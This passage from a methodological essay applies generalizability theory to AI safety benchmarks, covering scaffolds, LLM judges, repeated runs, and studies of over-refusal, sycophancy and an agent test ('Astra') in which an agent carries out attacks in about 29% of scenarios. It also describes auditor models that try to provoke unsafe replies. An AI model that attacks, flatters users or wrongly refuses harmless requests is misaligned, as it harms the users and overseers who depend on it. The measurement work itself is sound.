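Absolute error is larger in both cases. With the smaller interaction, the item main effect adds 474/200, or 2.4, and Φ is 0.74. Absolute error would be far larger if scaffolds also had a main effect that typically shifted all models together by 10 points (a variance of 100, taken from the item's share). Φ would then be about 0.19, while G would still be 0.79.

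### Why more items stop helping

In the second row of the table, unlimited items raise G only from 0.38 to 0.41 when the interaction is 36. The reason is visible in the error variance. As n_i grows, σ²(mi)/n_i and σ²(residual)/(n_i × n_a) shrink toward zero. The term σ²(ma)/n_a contains no n_i and stays where it is. The highest G that any number of items can reach is therefore

G(ceiling) = σ²(m) / (σ²(m) + σ²(ma)/n_a)

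With one scaffold, the ceiling is 25/26 = 0.96 in the first case and 25/61 = 0.41 in the second. The minimum detectable difference also cannot fall below 1.96 × √(2σ²(ma)/n_a), which is 2.8 points in the first case and 16.6 in the second. The same derivation applies to any other facet that interacts with the model. Anand has measured the ceiling for LLM judges, and Hardy and colleagues have measured it for scaffolds.

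Anand points out that the number of items needed to reach a target G rises steeply near the ceiling. With the smaller interaction and one scaffold, a G of 0.80 takes about 210 items, 0.90 takes about 620, and 0.95 takes about 3,500, while 0.97 cannot be reached. With the larger interaction, even a G of 0.5 is unattainable.

The ceiling formula assumes that the scaffolds are drawn independently from the class the reader cares about. Four light edits of one scaffold would count as four scaffolds in the formula but would give nearly the same results. Hardy and colleagues also note that benchmark developers often build a scaffold together with the benchmark it runs on.

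### Why a small share can be enough

In the example, models account for 25 of 1,600 squared points, or 1.6% of the variance of a single outcome. A single result on one item therefore provides almost no information about the models. Its G is 25/(25 + 300 + 1 + 800), or about 0.02.

Averaging over 200 items changes the proportions of the variance components. The components of 300 and 800 shrink to 1.5 and 4, and the item main effect cancels, but the component of 25 stays the same because a model's general tendency affects its score on every item. That component makes up 1.6% of the total variance before averaging, yet G can be 0.79 or 0.38, depending on whether the model-by-scaffold variance is 0.06% or 2.3% of the total. A component's share of the total is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much averaging reduces that component.

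Real data show the same pattern. On SciCode, a benchmark of research-level programming problems, Hardy and colleagues attributed about 6% of the variance to models and 72% to tasks, yet still estimated a G of 0.81 for ranking the models. These estimates use a log-odds scale. The choice of scale matters because every model solved fewer than 10% of the tasks, and the same analysis on raw percentages gave a lower G.

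### What a design can't separate

The residual of 800 combines chance within the run and the three-way interaction, which is an effect specific to that exact combination that would recur if the run were repeated. With one run per combination, no statistical method can separate the two, because each interaction effect is observed only once, added to a single draw of chance.

G can be calculated without separating interaction from chance, because both count as error, but the distinction matters for planning. Suppose the testers run every item four times in the single scaffold. If the variance of 800 is all chance, its contribution to the error falls from 4 to 1 and G rises from 0.79 to 0.88. If it is all interaction, the extra 600 runs per model leave G at 0.79. To learn how much of the variance is chance, the testers have to repeat at least some of the runs.

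Each repeat also has to produce a new response. When Anand first asked each judge to score the same answers several times, the service that relayed the requests returned stored copies of earlier replies in 99.8% of cases. An analysis of those data would have found no run-to-run variation in the judges' scores.

A test with a single scaffold has a worse problem, because every score of model A contains the same sum of ν(A) and A's interaction with that scaffold. An analyst can't tell from the data how much of A's advantage would remain with other scaffolds. An analyst who ignores the scaffold will count the interaction as signal, and the apparent variance between models will be 26 in the first case and 61 in the second. The results below assume that the residual is entirely chance.

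| What could have been different | G, interaction 1 | G, interaction 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Only chance within runs | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Chance and the sample of items | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Chance, items and the scaffold | 0.79 | 0.38 |

The rows correspond to three ways to interpret a gap between scores: as a difference between these systems on these items, between these systems on new items, or between the models under other scaffolds. A study with one scaffold, enough items and repeated runs can estimate the first two rows. In both, the test looks more reliable when the interaction between model and scaffold is large, because the scaffold spreads the systems further apart. For someone who wants to know about the models, that same spread is mostly error. Only the bottom row shows this, and a study with one scaffold has no data to estimate it.

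A paired comparison of item-level results also cannot detect the model-by-scaffold interaction when only one scaffold is used. It would give a standard error of about 3.3 points in both cases, but the correct values for comparing the models under other scaffolds are 3.6 and 9.1 points. Similarly, the model-by-grader interaction cannot be detected with a single grader.

Incomplete tables are harder to judge. For example, Hardy and colleagues used 29,923 runs of 54 models in 13 scaffolds on nine benchmarks, but 11 of the scaffolds appeared on only one benchmark. The table doesn't have to be complete, though. If model A ran only in scaffold 1, model B only in scaffold 2, and model C in both, then A and B can be compared through C, whose results show how the scaffolds differ in general. Without such a link, any estimate of the difference between A and B rests on assumptions.

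Separating two variance components requires results that share one condition but differ in the other, such as results for the same model on several benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues' data have this overlap because nine models ran on all nine benchmarks. But software often prints an estimate even when the overlap is missing, so an estimate in a table doesn't prove that the study could measure that component.

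### Estimating the components

The oldest method uses mean squares from the analysis of variance. In a complete table with one run per combination, the expected mean square is σ²(residual) + n_i × σ²(ma) for the model-by-scaffold interaction and σ²(residual) for the residual. Subtracting the second mean square from the first and dividing by n_i gives an estimate of σ²(ma), and similar subtractions give the other components.

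With five models, two scaffolds and 200 items, the interaction mean square should be about 1,000 when the model-by-scaffold interaction variance, σ²(ma), is 1, and the residual mean square should be about 800. But five models and two scaffolds provide only (5 − 1) × (2 − 1) = 4 independent comparisons (degrees of freedom), so the interaction mean square has a typical error of 71%. If the effects follow a normal distribution, the interaction mean square falls below 800 in nearly half of such studies, which makes the estimate of σ²(ma) negative. When σ²(ma) is 36, its estimate has a typical error of 28.

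Anand uses this method because it needs no iteration and so takes little compute to refit hundreds of times. When a component comes out negative, Anand reports its share as zero but keeps the negative value in the error calculation.

Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) finds the variances that make the observed results most likely, after accounting for the overall average and any other fixed effects. It works with incomplete tables and doesn't return negative variances. It is the usual choice in generalizability theory today, and Messing uses it. An estimate of exactly zero can simply mean that the study was too small to detect that source of variation.

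Mean squares and ordinary REML treat a yes/no result as if it were a measurement on an open-ended scale. That is tolerable at rates around 20% or 50%, but not near 0 or 100%, where many safety scores lie. The variance of a yes/no outcome is 1,600 squared percentage points at a rate of 20% and 196 at 2%, so a single residual variance can't describe two models with those rates. If all the models score zero on everything, every variance component is zero and G is undefined.

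Rates near zero can also make an interaction appear only because of the scale used. Suppose a scaffold lowers the log-odds of unsafe behaviour, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 1 for every model. A model at 20% drops to 8.4%, and one at 2% drops to 0.7%. The first model's drop is about nine times as large in percentage points, which looks like an interaction, even though the scaffold's effect in log-odds is the same for both. Changing the scale can stretch or compress the gaps between models but can't reverse their order, so a reversal like the one between the invented models A and B remains on any scale.

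Logistic mixed models add the deviations on the log-odds scale and convert the sum into a probability for each outcome. Hardy and colleagues fit such a model using Bayesian methods. They update broad prior distributions for the variances with the data to obtain a range of plausible values for each component and for G. The residual variance on the log-odds scale is fixed at π²/3, or about 3.3.

The choice of method can greatly change the estimated share of variance from each source. On SciCode, the task main effect accounted for 24% of the variance under the linear method, REML, and 72% under the Bayesian logistic model, while the residual fell from 58% to about 11%. Hardy and colleagues conclude that the linear method overstates noise on pass/fail benchmarks. However, the two methods' shares describe different scales, so a reader needs to check which scale each paper used before comparing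 shares across papers.

A drawback of the log-odds scale for safety scores is that it puts failure rates of 0.5% and 1% about as far apart as 20% and 33%, although on 200 items the first pair is the difference between one failure and two. A high G in log-odds therefore doesn't guarantee that the published percentages would keep their order in a new test.

Bayesian estimation doesn't make up for missing data either. With two or three scaffolds per benchmark, the prior still influences the estimate of scaffold variance, and Hardy and colleagues obtained distributions so skewed that the mean was two to five times the median. On several benchmarks, the 95% interval for the model variance reached zero. They recommend fitting the data by several methods and, if these disagree about which facets matter most, concluding that the benchmark has too little data to tell.

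Whatever the method, the number of models limits how precisely the signal, σ²(m), can be estimated. The signal is a variance between models, so five models give only four degrees of freedom for estimating it, however many runs each completes. In the example with the smaller interaction, assuming the error variance of 6.5 is known exactly, a G estimate of 0.79 from five models has a 95% interval of about 0.42 to 0.98. With 42 models, the interval is about 0.70 to 0.87.

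For this reason, Anand reports the minimum detectable difference as the main result. In a study with 42 systems and nine judges, the interval for this difference was about 7% either side of the estimate, while the interval for the variance between systems exceeded 100%. The narrower interval was partly due to the nine judges. In a study with five models and two scaffolds, the model-by-scaffold variance also has only four degrees of freedom, so the minimum detectable difference would be nearly as uncertain as G.

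## How much do repeated runs and graders change the result?

Testers can vary runs and graders without building anything new. They can run the same agent on the same item again, or give the log of a finished run to a second grader.

### The same agent on the same task

Mustahsan and colleagues ran most of their agents 64 times on each question. The questions came from GAIA, which requires web searches, calculations and other tool use, and from FRAMES, which requires an agent to combine facts from several documents. An LLM judge compared each answer with the correct one. They calculated the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance that comes from differences between questions.

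The ICC ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA and from 0.50 to 0.74 on FRAMES. The table shows some of the results for two OpenAI models with web search. The last column, calculated from the others, shows the standard error in the success rate due to chance variation between runs when each question is run once.

| Questions | Model | Correct | ICC | Error from chance, one run per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
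| GAIA level 1 (53 questions) | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.56 | 3.8 points |
| GAIA level 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.77 | 3.2 points |
| GAIA level 3 (26 questions) | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.30 | 4.1 points |
| GAIA level 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 6.0 points |
| FRAMES (50 questions) | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.74 | 3.5 points |
| FRAMES | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.50 | 4.2 points |

Mustahsan and colleagues class an ICC below 0.50 as poor reliability. On the hardest GAIA questions, GPT-4o's ICC is well below that threshold and GPT-5's is above it, yet a rerun would typically change GPT-5's success rate more. GPT-4o fails almost everything at that level, so its results vary little, either between questions or between runs of the same question. The ICC measures only what share of that small variance lies between questions. Similarly, on a safety benchmark where agents rarely misbehave, a low ICC may accompany a very steady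 misbehavior rate. Readers therefore need both the ICC and the rate, p, which together give the variance within items, (1 − ICC) × p(1 − p).

The team also advises trusting a gain in accuracy only if the ICC rises with it, but the FRAMES results suggest this is too strict. GPT-5 beat GPT-4o by 14 points even though its ICC was lower (0.50, compared with 0.74). With 64 runs per question, random variation between runs contributes only about half a point to the error of either model's accuracy, so it can't explain the gap. It is less certain that the gap would hold on other questions, because only 50 were tested.

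Estimates of the ICC from a few runs tend to be too high. For GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, the estimate was 0.43 after two runs and 0.30 after 64. The formula that Mustahsan and colleagues used treats all variation between the questions' averages as real differences between questions, but an average of two runs is strongly affected by chance.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times per task on GAIA and on τ-bench, which simulates customer-service work involving bookings and refunds. Where possible, they set the temperature to zero, which makes a model always choose its most likely next word. The outcomes still varied, because rounding in the hardware and the load on the provider's servers can change which word is most likely.

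Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all its runs agree, and 0.36 if four out of five do. Since (2p̂ − 1)² equals 1 − 4p̂(1 − p̂), the measure is the within-task variance on a reversed scale. It tends to be slightly too high when there are few repeats. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would score 0.2 on average with five runs per task, rather than 0.

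Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where the same team publishes current results, corrects an error in the preprint. The old formula overstated the variance by a quarter for five runs and gave a score of zero to every task whose runs did not all agree, so its result was in effect the share of tasks with unanimous runs. With the corrected formula, outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87 across the 15 agents. On 100 such tasks with one run each, random variation between runs of the same task would give the least consistent agent's rate a standard error of about 3.8 points and the most consistent agent's about 2.0.

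The agent with the lowest success rate in the tracker, 16.7%, has a consistency score of 0.80, higher than ten of the other 14 agents. It is consistent largely because it usually fails. An agent that misbehaved on every run of a safety benchmark would likewise get a perfect consistency score. Two of the newest models in the tracker, GPT-5.5 (the oldest of the three OpenAI models in the Astra test) and Claude Opus 4.7, did not improve on their predecessors' overall reliability scores on GAIA. Those scores combine consistency, robustness to faults and rewording, and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results.

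### A steady average over changing items

Some of the variation between runs of an agent test may come from the grader or from live websites. The benchmark in *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, 2026) rules out both. An agent answers 200 multiple-choice questions about water chemistry by writing an input file for a simulator, running it and reading the output. The simulator always gives the same output for the same input, and a program checks the letter the agent chose.

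Across three reruns of the full benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rates stayed within 1 point of each other. The range was 5.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 7.5 points for the older GPT-5.1, which scored between 48% and 55.5%. Run-to-run variation therefore depends on the model as well as the benchmark, so an error bar measured on one model can be badly wrong for another.

Zhang and colleagues also compared GPT-5.1's results question by question over four runs. The model got 42 questions right every time and 40 wrong every time. On the other 118, or 59%, the result changed at least once. That share depends on the number of runs, since each additional run is another chance for a result to change. An agent that tossed a coin for every question would change on 87.5% of them in four runs. Comparing runs two at a time avoids this problem. The published counts imply that any two runs of GPT-5.1 disagree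 on about 65 questions, or 32%.

The average moves much less than 32% because the changes go both ways. If 65 questions change independently and each is equally likely to improve or worsen, the typical net change is √65, or about 8 questions, which is 4 points. The observed reruns fit that calculation. The list of failures is much less stable than the failure rate. GPT-5.1 fails about 100 questions in a run. In the next run, it would get about 32 of those right and fail a similar number that it had previously got right. A safety team that listed problems from one run of an agent this variable would spend time on cases that no longer fail and miss others that do.

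### Repeated runs of safety tests

GAIA, FRAMES, τ-bench and the chemistry questions mainly test ability, but Rabanser and colleagues also had an LLM judge check the τ-bench logs for broken rules, such as a wrong refund or an unauthorized change. In the tracker, the share of tasks without a violation ranges from 67% to 99%. But outcome consistency is based on whether the agent completed the task, so it doesn't show whether an agent that broke a rule once would break it again on the same task.

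In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) repeated safety tests, but on chat models that don't use tools. One model, the auditor, plays a user and tries over several turns to draw unsafe replies from the target model. A judge then grades the conversation, and the grades become a score from 0 to 100. The team ran eight Norwegian scenarios ten times for each combination of target, auditor and judge.

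For targets with their safety training intact, the spread between single runs of the eight scenarios implies a standard error of about 3.5 points for a ten-run average, and about 5 points for the gap between two such averages. The team concludes that scores stabilize to within about a point by the tenth run, because a single run typically lay 8.3 points from the ten-run average and an average of nine runs lay 0.9 points from it. The 0.9 figure doesn't support that conclusion, because the nine runs are part of the ten. Leaving out one run always moves the average by one ninth of that run's distance from it, so a typical distance of 8.3 points would shrink to 0.9 in any data.

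Using more scenarios helps reduce the variation between runs. Gautam and colleagues later compared two families of models on 36 scenarios, where the standard deviation between runs was 4.4 points for one model and 5.0 for another. Averaging ten runs reduces the standard error of each model's score to about 1.5 points. The gaps of 6 to 14 points in three of the four matched pairs are therefore larger than variation between runs would usually produce, but the gap of 0.8 points in the fourth pair is not.

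### The average rate and the chance of at least one failure

Repeated runs also matter when one failure is enough to cause serious harm. Suppose an agent acts unsafely in 5% of runs. A company that gives it 1,000 different tasks should expect about 50 incidents, regardless of how much of the variance comes from items and how much from chance. If the tasks are independent draws from the population that the benchmark represents, the average rate p also gives the probability of at least one incident in k different tasks, which is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, or 64% for 20 tasks.

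As the uniform and deterministic systems showed, the effect of repeating the same task depends on how much the failure probabilities pᵢ differ between items. With an average failure rate of 5%, the share of items that fail at least once in 20 runs can be anywhere from 5% to 64%.

| Use | Quantity | Is the average rate enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting incidents over many different tasks | p | Yes |
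| Chance of any incident in k different tasks | 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ | Yes |
| Chance of any incident in a job the agent repeats k times | Average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ | No |
| Chance that an attacker succeeds within k tries at the same task | Average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ | No |

Two systems can rank in opposite orders depending on whether the score measures how often they fail across tasks or whether they ever fail when a task is repeated. Suppose one system has a 15% chance of failing on any run of any task, and another always fails the same 20% of tasks. If each task runs once, the first system fails less often on average. If each task runs ten times, the first system fails at least once on about 80% of tasks, while the second still fails on only 20%.

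Tests of ability use a counterpart to this measure, passᵏ, which *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) defines as the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at a task. The paper cites a τ-bench result in which GPT-4o completed 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt but only 25% on all eight. The second figure would have been about 2% (0.61⁸) if every task had been equally hard, and 61% if the agent had repeated itself exactly. The actual figure shows that tasks differ a great deal in difficulty and that chance still affects the result on many of them.

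Khanal and colleagues ran ten open-source models three times on each of 396 tasks in two scaffolds, for 23,392 completed runs. The models' capability ranking differed substantially from their reliability ranking. Again, the tasks tested ability in areas such as programming and document processing.

To estimate the chance of at least one failure in k runs, testers need at least k runs per item or an assumption about how the failure probabilities pᵢ vary across items. If an agent fails one of five runs on an item, the estimate for k = 2 is 40%, because 40% of the possible pairs of runs include the failure. This method can't give an estimate for k = 20 from only five runs. Five clean runs also don't show that an item is safe, since an agent with a 45% chance of failing each run would still produce five clean runs about 5% of the time.

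The Astra test had five runs per scenario. The expected share of scenarios in which Astra completes the attack at least once in five runs could be anywhere between 29% and 82%, given only the headline rate of 29.2%. The headline rate is what someone needs to estimate the total number of attacks over varied work, but someone whose agent returns to the same kind of stalled task every night needs the share of scenarios with at least one attack, which requires results for each scenario.

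### Nine judges and 42 systems

Anand collected about 350,000 judgments to measure how much the choice of LLM judge affects comparisons between systems. Forty-two systems answered questions from three chat benchmarks (MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard). A similar group of systems answered a fourth set, which Anand had screened for questions that separated systems well. Nine judges scored the answers from 0 to 5, with three repeats.

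Anand used two panels of judges to estimate the highest generalizability coefficient (G) that a single judge can reach. The full panel of nine included a deliberately weak judge, an older model of the kind found in published work, and a duplicate of one judge run through a different provider. The smaller panel left out these three and kept six current models. The table also shows how many judges are needed to reach a G of 0.8 with 30 items and three repeats.

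| Item set | Ceiling, nine judges | Judges for G = 0.8 | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges for G = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.60 | 25 | 0.80 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.71 | 7 | 0.83 | 3 |
| Screened set | 0.75 | 2 | 0.93 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.79 | 2 | 0.92 | 1 |

A ceiling of 0.60 means that the interaction between system and judge has two thirds as much variance as the lasting differences between systems, while a ceiling of 0.93 means it has less than a tenth as much. Anand treats the results from the six current judges as the main ones, because nobody assembling a panel today would choose the other three. Even with those six, the exact ceilings are uncertain. The 95% interval for MT-Bench runs from 0.68 to 0.87, so the ceiling could be above or below 0.8.

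The scoring instructions mattered about as much as the judges. Anand replaced a general rubric with MT-Bench's own template, keeping the prompts, systems and judges the same. The ceiling rose from 0.62 to 0.80, and the number of judges needed for a G of 0.8 fell from 18 to three. The new template also introduced a 1–10 scale and model answers for some questions, so the experiment can't show which change helped. But rewriting the instructions costs much less than paying for 15 more judges.

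A larger panel also adds less information if the judges are alike. In a separate test with five open-weight judges, disagreement was 2.17 times as large between model families as within them, after adjusting for how each judge used the scale. Two judges from one developer can agree and share the same bias.

The judges first looked perfectly consistent because stored replies were being reused, which was discovered only because Anand had logged an identifier for each response. Some judges also dropped out of the panel without an error message. They use part of their word limit for reasoning, so when the limit was just long enough for a score, they returned nothing. Both faults could also affect agent tests.

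For most of Anand's data, the judges rescored the same answer rather than scoring a new one from the system. These repeats therefore measure less than repeated runs of an agent would, and any luck in writing that answer counts as part of the interaction between system and item.

### Choosing between two answers

Anand also asked judges to choose the better of two answers instead of scoring one. Four judges compared 12 systems with a fixed baseline, GPT-4o mini, and saw each pair in both orders. The ceiling rose to 0.986 (95% interval 0.934 to 1.000) because the judges disagreed far less about which answer was better than about what score to give.

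That estimate comes from 11 systems with complete results, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to much newer models. Large differences between systems raise the ceiling. Without the 2023 models, the estimate was 0.954 in one order and 0.974 in the other. Anand argues that even the lower ends of the intervals, 0.934 and 0.824, are above every ceiling found with single scores. That is true for the nine-judge panel, but the six current judges reached single-score ceilings of 0.92 and 0.93 on two item sets, both above 0.824. With good judges and well-chosen items, the advantage of comparing pairs may be small.

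Comparing pairs also introduces a bias toward the answer shown first. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when the same answer came first rather than second. This advantage varied between systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25, so always putting the tested system first would not treat all systems equally. Testers can average over both orders, which doubles the number of comparisons. Even then, with 30 items and one judge, two systems had to differ by 19 points in win rate to be distinguishable. A benchmark with few items can therefore be imprecise even when its ceiling, which assumes unlimited items, is high.

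A judge who reads two logs can say which agent behaved worse, but this doesn't give a rate to check against a safety limit such as 5%. Also, if both agents behave well on most items, most pairs will be ties.

Anand's paper is a single-author preprint about chat answers, and applying it to agent safety is an inference. A single judge would set a ceiling there too, but the ceiling could be much higher or lower. A judge that only has to decide whether an agent delivered malicious code has less room for taste than one that rates essay quality. But an agent's log may run to hundreds of steps, and a judge can miss the one that matters.

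### Judges of safety

Messing's data are closer to the subject because the judges decided whether chat answers were safe. Messing used a fixed set of 141 answers that four models had given to 36 AILuminate prompts. Messing varied the judge, the wording of its instructions and the temperature, and had the judges score each answer repeatedly.

The interaction between judge and wording made up 12.4% of the variance of the average rating, while the general effect of wording made up less than 0.5%. A new wording therefore hardly changed the judges' ratings overall, but it made some judges stricter and others more lenient. A tester with a single judge could see a large effect of wording that would average out across a panel. Together, this interaction, the judges' general strictness and their disagreements over particular answers accounted for 73% of the variance, and for 68–83% after Messing removed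 any one judge.

Repeated scoring also contributed less than 0.5%, partly because averaging over 141 answers removes most of the inconsistency within a judge. A judge's repeated scores for a single answer varied considerably, and the amount of variation differed more than thirtyfold between hazard categories. The models answered each prompt only once, so the figure for repeated scoring doesn't measure how much a new run of the models would change the result.

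Messing then calculated how much different designs would reduce the standard error. Three judges with three wordings each would cut it by 49% compared with one judge and one wording, at nine times the cost. Increasing this to five wordings and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

Gautam and colleagues found seemingly the opposite in their Norwegian safety tests, where the target model influenced the score most. They report partial η², the variation due to a factor divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. It was 0.52 for the target, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. These values add up to more than 1 because each has a different denominator. As shares of the total variation, they are roughly 39% for the target, 14% for the auditor and 12% for the judge, with 36% unexplained. The conversion is approximate because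 the team didn't test weaker auditors and judges on stronger targets.

The auditor and judge effects in this analysis apply to all targets alike, so they cancel when targets are compared. The statistical model has no interaction terms, so any interactions are part of the unexplained 36%. At least one interaction seems to exist, because a GPT-5 auditor pushed all the safety-trained targets toward low scores and the differences between them collapsed. A weak auditor has the opposite problem of failing to provoke unsafe behaviour. The auditor therefore affects comparisons between models even if every judge agrees.

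Weak judges made serious errors too. Of the conversations that the GPT-5 judge rated severe, the smallest judge, with 4 billion parameters, rated 44% as minor or acceptable. The two largest local judges did so for about 10%, and the GPT-5 judge disagreed with itself in this way 4% of the time. A panel that includes the smallest judge would show much more disagreement than one without it, as in Anand's comparison of nine judges with six.

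### Why the studies give different shares

| Study | What the scores describe | Averaging before the split | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anand | 42 chat systems, MT-Bench items | None | Systems account for 4.5% of variance |
| Messing | 141 chat answers from four models | Over all answers | Judges' strictness accounts for 43.8% |
| Gautam and colleagues | Six versions of small and medium models | Over eight scenarios | Target has the largest effect, partial η² of 0.52 |

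Much of the difference between the two studies comes from averaging. Anand's 4.5% is a share of the variance in single ratings. Averaged over 30 items with one judge, the same data give a G of 0.46. This is close to the target's share in the Norwegian study, where each score was already an average over eight scenarios.

The studies also differed in how much their models varied. Gautam and colleagues tested models from 4 to 35 billion parameters, each in a normal version and in one with its ability to refuse removed. They report similar results when they analyse the two versions separately, so the altered models don't fully explain the findings, but the range of sizes remains a possible explanation. In Messing's data, by contrast, 94% of the ratings were "safe", and the judges disagreed mainly over the few borderline answers. Messing also counted differences between the four models as differences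 between items, so the analysis could not have revealed a small share for models. When Anand kept only ten current frontier models, the systems' share of the variance fell to between 1.9% and 4.2% on three of the four item sets.

The scoring method also matters. Messing applied the same analysis to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions scored with an answer key instead of a judge. Differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance of the average. An agent benchmark scored by code that inspects the environment, such as AgentDojo, should resemble MMLU in this respect, although a bad rule in the code can still cause consistent errors. A benchmark that uses an LLM to read logs is more likely to resemble AILuminate.

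Only Anand separately estimated the interaction between system and judge that sets the ceiling. Messing combines it with disagreement over individual prompts, and the Norwegian study includes it in the unexplained variation. To measure it for agents, testers would need to run each of several agents repeatedly and have several judges grade the same logs. Without repeated runs, they could mistake luck in one run for a judge's preference for that agent.

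## How much of a measured safety score reflects the model?

Scaffolds, question formats and benchmarks are harder to vary than judges, because each new condition means running every model again. Gringras's *Safety Under Scaffolding* did this with six models, four safety benchmarks and four ways of calling each model. The October 2026 version analyses 60,112 scored responses and revises several results from earlier versions.

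### Six models in four conditions

The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. In the direct condition, a model received each item in a single call. The other three conditions used scaffolds:

- In **ReAct**, the model had a calculator, a text search of the prompt and a scratchpad.
- In the **multi-agent** scaffold, a second copy of the model criticised the first answer for safety and accuracy, and the first copy could then revise it once.
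- In **map-reduce**, the model split the item into sub-questions, separate calls (workers) answered them, and a final call combined the results.

The benchmarks measure quite different things, but a higher score is safer on all of them.

| Benchmark | Items | Safe answer | Average safe rate, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 800 | The correct option about people in a short passage, which is "unknown" if the passage doesn't say | 90.8% |
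| TruthfulQA | 817 | The true option rather than a common misconception | 83.5% |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | 500 | Refusing a harmful request, or helping with a harmless one | 74.5% |
| Sycophancy | 500 | An option that doesn't echo the user's stated opinion | 33.8% |

Code extracted the chosen option on three of the benchmarks, and an LLM judge scored XSTest and OR-Bench, which have no options.

Gringras preregistered the study, publicly filing the hypotheses and main analysis before collecting the data. Gringras later made some changes, including changing the main statistical model and adding Mistral. The analysis excludes 2,696 of the 62,808 responses collected. Most of these are 2,000 sycophancy answers that were recorded under Gemini 3 Pro but came from an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro therefore has no sycophancy score, which matters later for the estimate of G.

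### Small averages and large exceptions

The models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when called directly, 75.1% in ReAct, 75.0% in the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% in map-reduce.

A small study can miss a large effect, so a non-significant difference doesn't prove that a scaffold is harmless. Gringras therefore set a margin of 2 points in advance and used an equivalence test, which required the whole 90% confidence interval to fall inside that margin. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lost 0.8 points and passed. Map-reduce lost 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or one extra unsafe answer for every 14 items.

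The table shows these changes by benchmark, in percentage points. The benchmark rows use only the items that a model answered in both conditions.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| All four | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

The multi-agent scaffold passed the equivalence test because its loss on BBQ and its gains on TruthfulQA and sycophancy nearly cancelled out. A different mix of benchmarks could have produced a different result. On individual benchmarks, only four of the eight comparisons for ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold fell within the equivalence margin.

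The loss on BBQ comes from too much caution. Accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% when the passage contained the answer, and rose slightly, from 96.8% to 98.6%, when it didn't. The critic was instructed to look for bias, and under its review models chose "unknown" more often, even when the passage named the person.

Averages over models hide just as much variation. Map-reduce lowered Opus's score by 15.5 points and DeepSeek's by 15.1 over all their benchmarks, while Llama and Gemini each gained slightly less than a point. On sycophancy, it hardly changed the average, but on the same items Opus fell by 16.8 points (from 49.0% to 32.2%) and Llama rose by 18.8 (from 11.0% to 29.8%). The gap between them shrank from 38 points to 2.4. Because the two scores moved in opposite directions, this interaction would remain on a log-odds scale.

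Gringras looked for an explanation in the sub-questions. When the sub-questions mentioned the user's political leaning, values or opinions, the final answer was sycophantic 74.6% of the time, compared with 60.3% otherwise. Opus's sub-questions mentioned them for half of the items and Llama's for a quarter. This is consistent with the two models moving in opposite directions, but the analysis was exploratory. The items that prompt a model to bring up politics may be the ones on which it would have agreed with the user anyway.

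### How map-reduce changes the test

A BBQ-style item might have a passage about Robert and Margaret, a question about which of them did something, and three options: Robert, Margaret and "not answerable". A model called directly receives all three options. In map-reduce, a worker may receive only a sub-question about who did it, with no indication that it can decline to answer. If the worker names Robert, the final call includes both the original options and the worker's answer.

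Gringras traced 150 items through the scaffold. Option labels appeared in 75 of the prompts for splitting items into sub-questions, but in only 8 of the 423 worker prompts. The workers were in effect answering open-ended questions, and the scaffold then used their answers in a multiple-choice test.

Gringras tested how much this mattered by adding the options to every worker's prompt and rerunning 200 items from BBQ and TruthfulQA with five models.

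| Model | Safe answers, direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Across all five models, giving the workers the options recovered 103 of the 173 lost answers, or 60%. The new prompt also told the workers to consider the options, so this figure doesn't cleanly measure how much of the loss came from a change of test. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to have caused the loss, because scores changed by between −0.4 and +5.5 points when a prompt asked the models to reason at length without splitting the item.

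The loss is real for anyone who sends multiple-choice questions through this scaffold. But an ordinary user's request has no answer options to lose, and on the combined XSTest and OR-Bench benchmark, the only one here without them, map-reduce raised the score, mainly by making models more compliant. Three quarters of those items are harmless requests, and map-reduce cut GPT-5.2's wrongful refusals of them from 57.1% to 37.1%. But Llama's refusals of harmful requests also fell, from 94.4% to 83.2%. An operator worried about misuse would call that second drop a loss of safety, even though the benchmark score can rise at the same time.

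### The same questions without options

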